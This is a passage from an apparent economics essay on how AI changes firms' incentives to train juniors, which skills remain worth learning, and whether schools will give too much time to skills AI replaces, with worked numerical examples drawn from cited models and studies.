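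**value of the training to the firm = T × Y × e^(−rT)**

This is highest when *T* is 1/*r*. The trainee then starts at *Y*/*e*, or 37 per cent of full output. AI that produces less than this on its own doesn't affect the plan. If AI produces more, the firm has to teach her enough at the start to beat it, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for her work. With a discount rate of 20 per cent:

| Yearly output of AI alone | Yearly output of a trained person with AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
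|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 5.0 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 | $216,000 |
| $150,000 | $450,000 | 3 | 5.0 | $828,000 |

In the third case, the firm won't train anyone if recruiting and supervising a trainee costs it $250,000. Yet the career would be worth $750,000 to the trainee in present value, so she would cover that cost if she could. The market fails because she can't pay in advance or make a binding promise to pay later. Garicano (2025) also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that training is more likely to collapse when taking on a beginner is expensive.

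In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo discusses two remedies. Trainees could accept lower pay for a long period after training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Both are costly, and the first works only if a firm can stop trainees from leaving early.

The ratio is hard to measure because few firms know what AI would produce in a job without human help. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the second case in the table, the ratio is well below *e*, but training is nearly as valuable as before.

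### When no market has failed

Automating junior work can reduce an economy's long-run output even if people can borrow freely and make any contract they need. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study people who choose between a job that needs no experience and a career that requires junior work before senior work. Automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, because senior workers gain from cheaper junior work. People value early pay more than late pay, so the career becomes less attractive if the saving from automation is small.

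Suppose a career pays $40,000 a year in its first half and $60,000 in its second, and people value a dollar earned in the second half at 50 cents today. Senior work accounts for 60 per cent of production costs. AI then does junior work for 10 per cent less than juniors cost before.

| | Junior pay | Senior pay | Sum | Sum with senior pay counted at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
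| AI 10% cheaper | $36,000 | $64,400 | $100,400 | $68,200 |
| AI 75% cheaper | $10,000 | $151,200 | $161,200 | $85,600 |

With the small saving, the career pays slightly more in total but is worth less to someone starting out. Some people choose the other job, and a generation later the economy has fewer experienced workers. Output falls because those people would have produced more over a lifetime in the career they avoided. With the large saving, the career becomes more attractive.

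People who are already senior when the automation arrives gain the most, since they get the higher senior pay without having been paid less as juniors. Asriyan and colleagues prove that any policy that prevented the fall in output would make somebody worse off. A government might still choose such a policy for the sake of later generations, but it wouldn't be correcting a market failure.

They tested the mechanism with American data on industrial robots. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose, and pay increased more steeply with age. With realistic savings from robots, their model still predicts that total output rises, but much of the gain disappears as people leave the labour force. Robots are a poor guide to the size of AI's effects, but the rising return to early experience in AI-exposed occupations also fits the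 mechanism.

### An employer's reasons to preserve skill

An employer may keep people in practice because AI sometimes fails. Suppose AI completes 90 tasks an hour and a programmer completes 50. If she replaces the AI for a tenth of each hour that it is available, the company completes 4 fewer tasks in that hour. If a year of this practice raises her speed to 60 tasks an hour, the company completes 10 more tasks in each hour that the AI is down.

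If the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, practice reduces output by 3.8 tasks an hour for a year and then saves half a task an hour. The company needs more than seven years to make up the lost output, or about 40 years if the AI fails only 1 per cent of the time. More reliable AI can therefore make it unprofitable to maintain the skill, although a company would give up far more output for practice if a failure could injure someone or take down a bank's payment system.

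Singh and colleagues analyse this choice with a model in which workers are less productive than AI. If workers can't change employers, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who improve fastest and have the most room to improve. If workers can move, they favour jobs that build skills other employers value. Firms may then give more practice to the most skilled of these workers, because they gain the most from further skill and the firm loses less output while they practise. A beginner like the bookkeeper could therefore get less practice when employers compete for staff by offering them a chance to learn.

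In this model, more reliable AI reduces the need for a human fallback, but people also learn from working with a system that functions most of the time, so practice can be most worthwhile when reliability is moderate. More capable AI gives workers more to learn from it, which encourages firms to offer practice when workers are mobile.

Competition may also discourage training, because a firm loses its investment when a trained worker leaves. In Singh and colleagues' model, this happens when workers give little thought to how much they would learn in a job. The model also assumes that firms can't compete on pay, which is more realistic for employers with fixed salary bands than for start-ups. It is theoretical, and the effect of mobility on who gets to practise is still untested. But some employers deliberately preserve practice. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame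 a problem themselves before they use AI.

### What employers plan and what they have done

Many employers say they would train fewer people if they expected more automation. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, gave recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms hypothetical automation scenarios for over 100 occupations. The recruiters planned larger cuts in training places in scenarios where automation covered more tasks or arrived sooner.

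The experiment separated two reasons for the cuts. Firms might train fewer people because they expect to need fewer specialists, or they might cut training even though they will still need specialists. The second reason, which is closer to what these models predict, explained less than a third of the average cut, but much more when automation would cover a large share of the tasks. The cuts were plans for imagined situations, and firms might act differently when they run short of specialists.

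Evidence from Germany is more encouraging. Muehlemann (2025) followed a representative panel of firms there from 2019 to 2023. Among firms that trained apprentices, those that adopted AI and kept using it took on 14 per cent more new apprentices, though AI had no clear link with whether a firm trained apprentices at all. The result shows that firms can adopt AI and expand training at the same time. However, only 6.1 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI by 2023, and most of that AI was probably much less capable of junior office work than current systems.

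The fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs is consistent with all these theories, so it can't show which is right. It could also happen if junior work taught people nothing. To test Ide's theory, researchers would need to follow beginners and their mentors from firm to firm. To test Garicano and Rayo's, they would need to measure the expertise leverage ratio in many occupations and see whether training shrinks where the ratio is low.

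In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues are using a randomised trial with final-year IT apprentices in Germany to study the more basic question of whether access to AI lets apprentices do a wider range of tasks or leaves them with a poorer understanding of their work. Afrouzi and colleagues' theory will be harder to test, because it predicts that two similar industries could pay the same price for the same AI and still differ in whether their beginners learn anything.

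## Why a skill that AI can perform may still be worth learning

A skill can be worth learning even if nobody will pay for it. Few employers need anyone to do sums by hand, but a child who can't do them will probably struggle with algebra. A skill can help a person learn other skills, use AI and manage her life outside work, and we miss these benefits if we only compare how much AI lowers the skill's wage with how much easier it makes the skill to learn.

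### Skills as inputs to other skills

Suppose each point of programming skill also makes the bookkeeper better at designing accounting systems, even if she spends no extra time studying design. If programming is skill A and design is skill B, a unit of A has two sources of value:

**value of one more unit of A = w_A + w_B × ∂B/∂A**

Here *w_A* and *w_B* are the pay per unit of skills A and B, and ∂*B*/∂*A* is the amount of B that one more unit of A adds.

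| | Pay for a point of programming | Pay for a point of design | Design gained per point of programming | Value of a point of programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200 | $300 | 0.3 | $290 |
| AI writes the code | $0 | $300 | 0.3 | $90 |
| AI writes the code, and design takes less knowledge of programming | $0 | $300 | 0.1 | $30 |
| AI does both | $0 | $0 | 0.3 | $0 |

In the second row, programming earns nothing directly but is still worth $90 a point. The pay for design would have to rise from $300 to about $970 to make up fully for the lost programming wage.

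Even if learning programming has value for her, another use of her time may be worth more. If an hour of studying programming raises her skill in it by a tenth of a point, it adds 0.03 points of design, worth $9 a year. An hour spent on design might add 0.05 points, worth $15 a year. She should then study design until not knowing enough programming slows her down so much that an hour of programming helps more.

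Arithmetic is a useful test because calculators took it over decades ago. In *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14, drawing on 66 meta-analyses that cover more than 3,000 studies. They conclude, as quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, while secondary pupils should have freer access. They also found that when teachers build calculators into lessons on mental and other methods, pupils get better at arithmetic without a calculator and tend to use one less often but more sensibly. They rate the strength of this evidence as high.

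A machine that performs a skill can also help to teach it. The evidence that arithmetic helps with later learning is weaker. Pupils who lack fluent recall may have difficulty with harder maths, according to Education Business' *Calculators can improve pupil's maths skills, but shouldn't be used every day*. But some of them may struggle with both recall and harder maths for another reason, such as poor teaching.

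Calculators also left algebra to people, whereas AI can do algebra and much of the work that uses it. In the formula, calculators lowered *w_A* but not *w_B*, while AI can lower both. A machine can also replace a skill that students once needed to learn other skills. Students no longer work out square roots by hand, but they can still learn algebra. The parts of arithmetic most likely to keep their value are those that help a student follow the next lesson, such as a sense of roughly how large an answer should be.

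### Early skills and later learning

The economics of childhood offers a more general version of the argument. In *The Technology of Skill Formation*, Cunha and Heckman (2007) model a child's skills at each stage as the result of her parents' characteristics, her existing skills and new investment in her. They use the term "self-productivity" for the way skills at one stage add to skills at the next, and "dynamic complementarity" for the way existing skills also make new investment more productive. For example, a child who feels emotionally secure explores more and learns more vigorously.

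Early investment also needs later investment to be effective. Cunha and Heckman cite a 1995 study of Head Start, an American preschool programme, in which the performance of minority children declined after they left and returned to disadvantaged environments. By the same logic, a pupil who never goes beyond arithmetic gets little benefit from it as a basis for learning other skills.

This research is mostly about broad abilities in young children, so it only weakly supports teaching a 30-year-old to program. VoxChina's *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* reports that even among children, dynamic complementarity varies with skill level and ability. New skills also emerge at each stage of development, often different in kind from earlier ones, which may help explain why some early gains fade.

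*Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2025) studies adults using American survey data and 70 million job changes. It infers that one skill builds on another if occupations that require the first nearly always require the second, but not the reverse. Skills that fit this nested pattern more closely earn higher wage premiums, take longer to acquire and are less likely to be automated. The method shows which skills jobs require together, but not whether a person must learn the basic one first, or whether she would still have to if AI could perform it for her.

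### Directing AI

People may need some knowledge of a skill to direct an AI system that performs it. A manager who can't program can ask AI for a new payroll system, but she may not realise that a small change to the old one would be enough.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models work as a series of improvements to a product or a decision. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice a possible improvement. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, as a doctor does when she picks a treatment after a diagnosis.

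In the simplest version, a worker notices the next improvement with probability *γ* and stops when she fails to notice one. Her work is worth:

**expected value = γ / (1 − γ) × net benefit of each improvement**

A worker with a *γ* of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with a *γ* of 0.8 makes four. If an AI tool raises the net benefit of each improvement from $100 to $150, the first worker gains $50 and the second gains $200. AI therefore makes opportunity judgment more valuable while it replaces implementation skill.

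Payoff judgment, or knowing what to do with a success, is a less certain complement to AI. Workers put in less effort when they have a tool, so success can become less likely even if the tool is good. When that happens, payoff judgment is worth less than before.

Agrawal and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés in which randomly chosen university debaters received an AI tool. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the other three as judgment. This interpretation fits the model, but the experiment didn't measure implementation and judgment separately.

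The model doesn't show whether the bookkeeper should learn to program, because it assumes that judgment and implementation skill are unrelated. She needs the practice, even though AI writes better code, if writing programs is the only way to learn to spot a bad design, but she can skip much of the coding if she can learn this by reading about failed projects. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who worked with AI did worst on questions about debugging, which suggests that she needs the practice.

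### Whether checking still pays as AI improves

Checking AI's work becomes less valuable as errors become rarer, unless the errors are very expensive:

**gain from a check = chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error − cost of the check**

Suppose the bookkeeper catches 60 per cent of the errors in AI-written programs, and each check costs her employer $30.

| Programs with an error | Cost of an error | Gain from one check |
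|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $30 |
| 1% | $2,000 | −$18 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $90 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | −$18 |

Cheaper AI may lead companies to produce many more programs, but this increases the demand for checkers only where each check is still worth its cost. A second AI system can also do the checking. If it removes nine-tenths of the errors for a few cents, the case in the third row becomes the case in the fourth, and the employer no longer needs her to check.

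She may also get worse at checking as errors become rarer, because she gets less practice, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. The employer might still want a person to check the work if a regulator or insurer requires it, but requiring someone to sign off on the work doesn't guarantee high pay for understanding it.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools make full automation less likely. Suppose a person has a *γ* of 0.8 and an automated system notices opportunities 90 per cent as well, so its *γ* is 0.72. Each missed opportunity ends the process, so the system makes about 2.6 improvements on average, compared with the person's four. A better tool makes each of the person's improvements more valuable, which increases her advantage over the system.

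The argument assumes that the system's judgment is fixed before the work begins and that the better tool helps the person but not the automated system. These assumptions fit a fraud filter with preset rules better than an AI agent that changes its plan partway through a task. If the system detected opportunities 99 per cent as well as the person, it would make 3.8 improvements, and a modest cost saving would be enough to justify automation.

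### Stopping at the basics or going all the way

AI might also lower pay most for people with middling skill. A little programming helps people give AI clear instructions, and experts can supervise complicated systems, but AI might replace those in between. Peterson models this with three tiers of pay for skill A. Experts earn the most, and the middle tier earns no more than people with basic skill.

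Skill A pays a fixed amount within each tier. Once a student has entered a tier, more study of A adds nothing to her pay until she reaches the next one, while the same hours spent on skill B would raise it. Her best plan is therefore to study A only long enough to enter some tier. The middle tier takes more study than the basic tier and pays no more, so she chooses between the basic and expert tiers.

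Suppose a student has 900 hours to divide between programming and negotiation. After *t* hours of negotiation, she has 2√*t* points, each worth $200 a year. The middle tier of programming starts at 100 hours and the expert tier at 500.

| Hours of programming | Tier | Yearly pay for programming | Yearly pay for negotiation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
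| 100 | Middle | $5,000 | $11,314 | $16,314 |
| 300 | Middle | $5,000 | $9,798 | $14,798 |
| 500 | Expert | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 600 | Expert | $12,000 | $6,928 | $18,928 |

She should become an expert, because the extra $6,000 of programming pay exceeds the $4,000 of negotiation pay she gives up. If expert pay fell below $10,000, she should not study programming at all.

The advice to avoid the middle follows from the assumed pay schedule. If the middle tier paid $7,000 and experts $9,000, the best plan would be to study for 100 hours and stop. Peterson gives reasons why pay might dip in the middle, but doesn't estimate the dip from wages. He predicts that students' skills would cluster at the two thresholds, and researchers could test this prediction.

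The basic tier is also odd because it starts at zero, so someone who has never seen a line of code receives the same basic pay as someone who can read a simple program. Peterson's case for basic literacy would need its own threshold. If the basics took 40 hours to learn, they would cost the student $270 a year in negotiation pay, so learning them would be worthwhile if they raised her pay by more than that.

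A real student also has to pass through the middle tier to become an expert, and she may not finish. If she studies for 500 hours and falls just short, she earns $13,000. She should aim for expertise only if her chance of reaching it is above 71 per cent, even though experts earn the most.

### Whether the expert tier is safe

Peterson leaves open whether AI raises or lowers expert pay. In late 2026, expertise alone seems unlikely to protect that pay well. AI systems can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Experts' pay for knowing a particular company's needs or taking responsibility for a decision is safer than their pay for solving hard, well-specified problems.

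AI could also raise the standard for counting as an expert, which Peterson's model holds fixed. If expert pay stayed the same but the student needed 700 hours instead of 500 to become an expert, she would earn $17,657 in total, less than she would with no programming at all.

Easier learning can offset lower pay. Suppose expert pay falls to $9,000 but an AI tutor helps her learn programming 30 per cent faster. On a learning curve like the bookkeeper's, she reaches the expert tier in about 300 hours and earns about $18,800, so becoming an expert is worthwhile again.

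In American occupations exposed to AI, the extra pay that comes with early years of experience rose after ChatGPT's release, which is mildly encouraging for experienced people. But years of work are not the same as expertise, and employers may have kept experienced staff because the AI of the time could not do the work without them.

### Skills that come from first-personal experience

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that the safest skills, at any level, are those people gain by living through situations. He calls these first-personal skills, such as a teacher's ability to notice that a student has stopped listening. He contrasts them with distributional skills, such as legal research, which AI can learn from text and other records. His opening example is IKEA, whose chatbot came to resolve about 47 per cent of customer enquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre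 workers as remote interior design advisers.

In Wong's model, every task combines the two kinds of skill, and either a person or an AI system does the whole task. AI has no first-personal skill. The result depends on whether distributional skill can make up for its absence. Suppose both kinds count equally:

| | Worker with 10 units of each | AI with 1,000 distributional units and no first-personal ones | AI with 1,000 distributional units and 6 first-personal ones |
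|---|---|---|---|
| Task needs both kinds (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 10 | 0 | 11.9 |
| One kind can replace the other (elasticity 2) | 10 | 250 | 290 |

AI can never do the first task without first-personal skill, however cheap computing becomes. As other goods and services get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work that only people can do, and pay for first-personal skill rises. This is a version of the Baumol effect, in which services that machines can't speed up become more expensive relative to everything else. Wong cites estimates that, since 1950, American prices for personal services and education have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices.

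In his main simulation, the real wage for first-personal skill eventually reaches about 4.5 times its level before AI. The wage for distributional skill first falls by 6 per cent, then rises to about 3.3 times its old level. It recovers because people need knowledge to do the protected tasks well. A doctor who reads patients perfectly but knows no medicine is of little use, so medical knowledge would still be worth learning even though AI has it too.

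That last conclusion assumes that one worker or one AI system does each task alone. In the first row of the table, a worker's output rises from 10 to 13.3 when she raises her distributional skill from 10 units to 20. If she could add AI's 1,000 units to her own, she would produce about 19.8 whether she had 10 or 20. Her own knowledge would then be worth almost nothing, as in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model, and a kind person with an AI system could compete with the doctor.

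The conclusion depends even more on the assumption that AI has exactly zero first-personal skill. In the table, AI with slightly more than half the worker's first-personal skill would outperform her at the protected task. Wong argues that records contain only what such skill produces, not the experience behind it. But clients pay for the result, and an AI system that can learn from millions of recorded conversations which replies calm people down may not need to have felt anything. People may still insist on a human for some work, such as sitting with a dying patient, but that would be because of their preferences rather than a gap in AI's training data.

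Wong's evidence for a limit on AI includes a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a case combining company data with an executive interview when they used GPT-4. But GPT-4 may have failed because it lacked the necessary reasoning ability, rather than because it lacked first-personal experience.

The simulated wages also depend on which tasks are protected. If the protected tasks mostly need distributional skill, the wage for that skill rises by 36 per cent relative to the wage for first-personal skill, instead of falling by 28 per cent. Wong considers that case less realistic, because AI has so far made most progress on work that needs little first-personal skill. The wage for first-personal skill eventually rises about 2.6-fold to 15-fold, depending on how many tasks are protected.

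Wong's occupational data are useful even without the forecast. He scored 746 American occupations by how much they involve caring for, persuading and working with other people. Nurses and primary-school teachers scored much higher than office clerks, paralegals and bookkeepers, although all five occupations are about equally exposed to AI on standard measures. If Wong is right, a bookkeeper would gain more from learning to advise clients than from learning to program, although she would need enough accounting knowledge to give good advice.

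### Learning apart from pay

Education has benefits that don't appear in wages. Peterson cites a 2011 review by Oreopoulos and Salvanes that links schooling to better health, more stable families and greater trust in other people. These benefits come from schooling as a whole, so they are a weak argument for learning any one subject. Students might get the same benefits if their school replaced programming with history.

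People can also value a skill for reasons other than pay. The bookkeeper might enjoy her evenings of study, or she might be glad to know how to program whether or not anyone pays her for it. These two motives affect her response to AI differently. The table uses the figures from the earlier example, in which a point of skill earned her $1,000, an hour of study cost her $50, and AI made learning 30 per cent faster but cut the pay by 40 per cent.

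| | Hours of study before AI | Hours of study after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only about pay | 400 | 243 | −39% |
| She enjoys each hour of study, worth $10 to her | 625 | 380 | −39% |
| She values each point of skill at $500 apart from pay | 900 | 818 | −9% |

A learner who enjoys the lessons studies longer, but she cuts back by the same percentage when the wage falls. If she values the skill itself, the lower wage reduces only part of what she gains, and faster learning makes up for most of the loss.

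AI can reduce this private value too. A man learning Portuguese to talk to his wife's parents may give up once a translation app works well at the dinner table. But people still take chess lessons, decades after computers became better than any human player, because they want to play the game and not just know the best move.

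## Whether schools will teach too much of what AI replaces

The bookkeeper can stop studying programming whenever it no longer seems worthwhile, but most teenagers study whatever is on the timetable. Peterson argues that the people who set timetables will give too much time to the skills that AI is making less valuable. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes some skills easier to teach than others.
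2. Those are the skills it replaces at work.
3. Schools respond to the gains in teaching, but value each skill at what it paid in the past.
4. Schools therefore give too much time to the skills AI replaces.

His model again divides a fixed number of hours between skill A, which AI both teaches and replaces, and skill B. The informed planner, as before, foresees how AI will change wages. The naive planner counts the gains from AI teaching but still values the skills at their wages before AI spread. The skill mismatch is the difference between the shares of time the two planners give to skill A.

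The naive planner may be doing what the job rewards. A head teacher is judged on this summer's exam results, and nobody will check what the pupils earn at 30. She also can't look up what programming will pay in ten years, because no market today prices future skills. Peterson therefore blames the institution and its incentives for the mistake.

### What the wrong timetable costs

Suppose a school has 800 hours to divide between programming and negotiation. Without AI, *t* hours of either subject give a student 2√*t* points of skill, and each point adds $200 a year to the student's pay. Splitting the time evenly maximizes that pay. AI then makes programming 50 per cent easier to learn and cuts its pay by 40 per cent, to $120 a point.

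With this learning curve, students earn most when:

**time on A / time on B = (a × w_A / w_B)²**

Here *a* is learning productivity in programming, and *w_A* and *w_B* are the two wages, as before. The naive planner uses the old wages, so the ratio is 1.5², or 2.25. The informed planner uses the new wages, so the ratio is 0.9², or 0.81.

| | Time on programming | Points of programming | Points of negotiation | Yearly pay for both skills |
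|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 40 | 40 | $16,000 |
| Naive planner | 69% | 70.6 | 31.4 | $14,748 |
| Informed planner | 45% | 56.8 | 42.1 | $15,221 |
| Timetable left alone | 50% | 60 | 40 | $15,200 |

The naive planner responds only to the teaching gains, and the students earn about 3 per cent less than they could have. If the school had left the timetable alone, they would have lost only 0.1 per cent. Responding only to the teaching gains would be better than leaving the timetable alone if the pay for programming instead fell by less than about 19 per cent.

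The naive planner's mistake would not show up in exam results. Students on that planner's timetable finish with 102 points across the two subjects, compared with 100 under the old timetable and about 99 under the informed planner's, so a league table based on points would rank the naive planner's school first.

If AI doubles learning productivity in programming and pay still falls by 40 per cent, the naive planner gives programming 80 per cent of the time and the informed planner gives it 59 per cent. The informed planner teaches more programming than before AI, because easier learning outweighs lower pay. This contradicts Assumption 7, under which lower pay always outweighs easier learning. But the naive planner still teaches too much programming. The planners differ only in the wages they use, so the naive one gives skill A too much time whenever its pay has fallen relative to B's.

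Peterson relies on Assumption 7 for the stronger claim that the mismatch keeps growing as AI spreads. Without that assumption, the mismatch can shrink. It falls from 24 percentage points when AI raises learning productivity by 50% to 21 points when AI doubles it, because at that point both planners want to spend most of the time on programming.

### The survey of educators

Peterson tested the second premise. He asked a convenience sample of 20 educators how AI would affect the efficiency of teaching various skills. Each rated eight skills on a five-point scale, from a loss of at least 30 per cent to a gain of at least 30 per cent. They gave 152 ratings of 90 skills in total.

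To estimate how much AI would disrupt the same skills at work, he had six language models compare pairs of skills and pick the one AI would affect more over the next five to ten years. He turned each model's picks into a ranking with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, and combined the six rankings into an index.

The rank correlation between the educators' ratings and the index was 0.377. If we ignore ties, then in about 69 per cent of pairs of skills, the skill that AI was expected to help teach more was also the one it was expected to disrupt more. If the ratings and the index were unrelated, the figure would be 50 per cent. The margin of error for the correlation runs from 0.25 to 0.49, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

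However, the language models were told to count both AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them, so a skill that AI makes more valuable could rank as highly in the index as one it makes worthless. The survey suggests that AI will help to teach the skills it affects at work, but Peterson's argument holds only if pay for those skills also falls.

There are also few ratings, fewer than two per skill, and both measures are opinions about the future. Someone who thinks AI is good at data entry may assume it is also good at teaching data entry. Peterson calls the evidence only "suggestive".

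### Closed and open skills

Peterson explains the correlation by dividing skills into closed and open ones. Closed skills, such as solving an equation, follow a procedure and produce a checkable answer. Open skills, such as critical thinking, depend on context and judgment. On a scale from −2 to 2, the educators rated AI's effect on teaching at 0.53 for closed skills and −0.31 for open ones. The language models also predicted that AI would disrupt closed skills more than open ones.

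Checkable answers could make a skill both easier for AI to disrupt and easier for AI to teach. Developers can train an AI system on equations by rewarding it for each correct step, and the trained system can then find the step where a student went wrong. Negotiation offers neither advantage, because two experts may disagree about whether a concession was wise. But checkable answers explain only part of the link between teaching gains and disruption, which weakened by nearly 40 per cent when Peterson allowed for them.

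Mathematics is a difficult case for this theory. It is about as closed as a school subject can be, yet it keeps much of its value in Althoff and Reichardt's simulation, while verbal skill loses the most. They had language models rate tasks, and the ratings predicted that AI would reduce the skill needed for writing, judgment and critical thinking more than for most other things. But Peterson gives critical thinking as an example of an open skill.

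If Althoff and Reichardt are right, a school that gives more time to mathematics because AI teaches it well may be making a good decision for the wrong reason. In the 800-hour example, the correct share for skill A is 69 per cent if its relative pay doesn't change and 73 per cent if its relative pay rises by 10 per cent. In the second case, the naive planner teaches too little of it.

But Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs ranking that puts computer science, statistics and decision sciences among the degrees with the highest risk of displacement, and nursing and education among the safest. Goldman's analysts looked at which occupations recent graduates worked in and weighted each occupation by a score for its automation risk. All these rankings depend on estimates of what AI can do. Althoff and Reichardt took theirs from language models that were much weaker at mathematics than those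 of late 2026, and so did Peterson, so mathematics may be less safe than the simulation implies.

Data on graduates' pay so far gives little support to the second premise. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, measured how much the content of degree courses overlapped with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the more exposed courses earned more and found jobs faster, according to the Economic Innovation Group's summary. Students on those courses may have been stronger candidates anyway, and Frank and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of AI. They also used syllabuses written before 2020, so their measure can't show whether colleges have since changed what they teach.

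AI can affect a skill without replacing it. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classifies 78.7 per cent of the AI use in an Anthropic dataset as helping people with tasks and 21.3 per cent as doing tasks for them. But nearly 30 per cent of all the use was people learning something, so the larger figure partly reflects people using AI to learn. AI that only helps with a task can also lower the pay for a skill if it lets many more people do the work.

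### Persistence and other traits that schools don't count

Schools may also neglect traits such as persistence and creativity, which employers value but exams rarely measure. Peterson adds these traits to his model, assuming that students develop them more through skill B than through skill A, that AI teaching tools weaken these traits, and that the tools do more harm when students spend more time on A.

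A planner who ignores these traits then gives A too much time even before AI spreads, and the loss grows as AI improves. Predicting wages correctly wouldn't fix this, because the planner would still be ignoring the traits.

In the 800-hour example, suppose an hour of negotiation builds more persistence than an hour of programming, and the difference is worth $2 a year to the student and the people around her. A planner who counted this would cut programming from 45 to 35 per cent of the timetable. The cost of the naive planner's timetable would double, from $473 to about $945 a year for each student. These figures include only the effect of moving time between subjects and exclude any harm from the teaching tools.

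The assumption that AI tools weaken persistence has some experimental support. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5 on all but the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so skipping was a measure of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

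| | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, earlier access to AI | 57% | 20% |
| First experiment, no AI | 74% | 11% |
| Second experiment, earlier access to AI | 71% | 10% |
| Second experiment, no AI | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI. The difference in solving was smaller in that experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

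How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the AI, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

Skipping a fraction problem after fifteen minutes with a chatbot is also very different from losing the habit of persistence over years of schooling. Teaching software doesn't have to make students give up sooner, since students with the Socratic tutor described earlier practised for nearly twice as long as others. The assumption therefore fits software that gives answers better than AI teaching in general.

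### Buying too much teaching software

Schools also choose how much AI to use within a subject. Peterson's second extension predicts that they will use too much because they overestimate what skill A will pay and ignore any harm to traits such as persistence.

Suppose a program that teaches coding adds 5 points to a student's skill if she uses it for an hour a week. A second weekly hour adds 4 more points, a third adds 3, and so on. Each weekly hour also weakens her persistence by an amount worth $100 a year.

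| Weekly hour of software | Points it adds | Value at the old wage of $200 | Value at the new wage of $120 | Value after the harm to persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | $1,000 | $600 | $500 |
| Second | 4 | $800 | $480 | $380 |
| Third | 3 | $600 | $360 | $260 |
| Fourth | 2 | $400 | $240 | $140 |
| Fifth | 1 | $200 | $120 | $20 |

If each weekly hour of software costs the equivalent of $300 in yearly pay, the naive school buys four hours a week. A school that knew the new wage would buy three, and one that also counted the harm to persistence would buy two.

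Cheaper software leads both the naive school and the fully informed planner to buy more hours, but it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them. At $50 an hour, the naive school would buy five hours and the informed planner four. In Peterson's model, the gap widens only if the benefit of an extra hour falls faster for the informed planner than for the naive school. In this example it falls more slowly, because the informed planner puts a lower price on each point.

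He expects the problem to be worst in poor schools, which have the most to gain from a cheap product that raises test scores. Richer schools might use AI alongside teachers who make pupils explain their reasoning. He gives no data, but his prediction fits the trials in which AI worked better as a supplement to teaching than as a replacement.

### Whether real schools behave like the naive planner

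The naive planner in the model never updates the wages. A real school authority would probably notice a large fall in pay eventually, and in the model even a late update avoids most of the loss. Suppose the pay for programming falls by the same percentage each year and is 40 per cent lower after ten years. A planner who used wages from five years earlier would then give programming 57 per cent of the time. Students would lose about 0.8 per cent of their pay from the two skills, compared with 3 per cent if the planner still used the original wages.

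Peterson also leaves out the effect of schools on wages. If a whole country adopted the naive timetable, employers would have far more programming skill and less negotiating skill available. If the pay for programming relative to negotiation fell by half a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its relative supply, it would end up 60 per cent below its old level, instead of the 40 per cent that AI alone would cause. An informed planner who foresaw this would give programming 40 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent.

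The added supply of workers therefore makes teaching too much of what AI replaces a more expensive mistake. It also makes the mistake easier to spot, since graduates' pay would drop quickly. Schools might then overcorrect and produce the kind of cycle of shortages and surpluses that economists have described among engineers.

Real schools may also change too slowly to make this mistake. Light collected about 1.1 million American college syllabuses, mostly from large public universities, to see what changed after ChatGPT's release. By autumn 2025, most courses had a rule about using AI. But instructors had shifted little of the grade to exams and class participation, where students can't easily present AI's work as their own. They had changed their courses far more during the pandemic, when they couldn't teach in the usual way.

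This sort of inertia, which people usually criticise in universities, would cost each student only $21 a year in the 800-hour example. The syllabuses are indirect evidence, though, because they show how instructors run a course and not how students divide their time between subjects.

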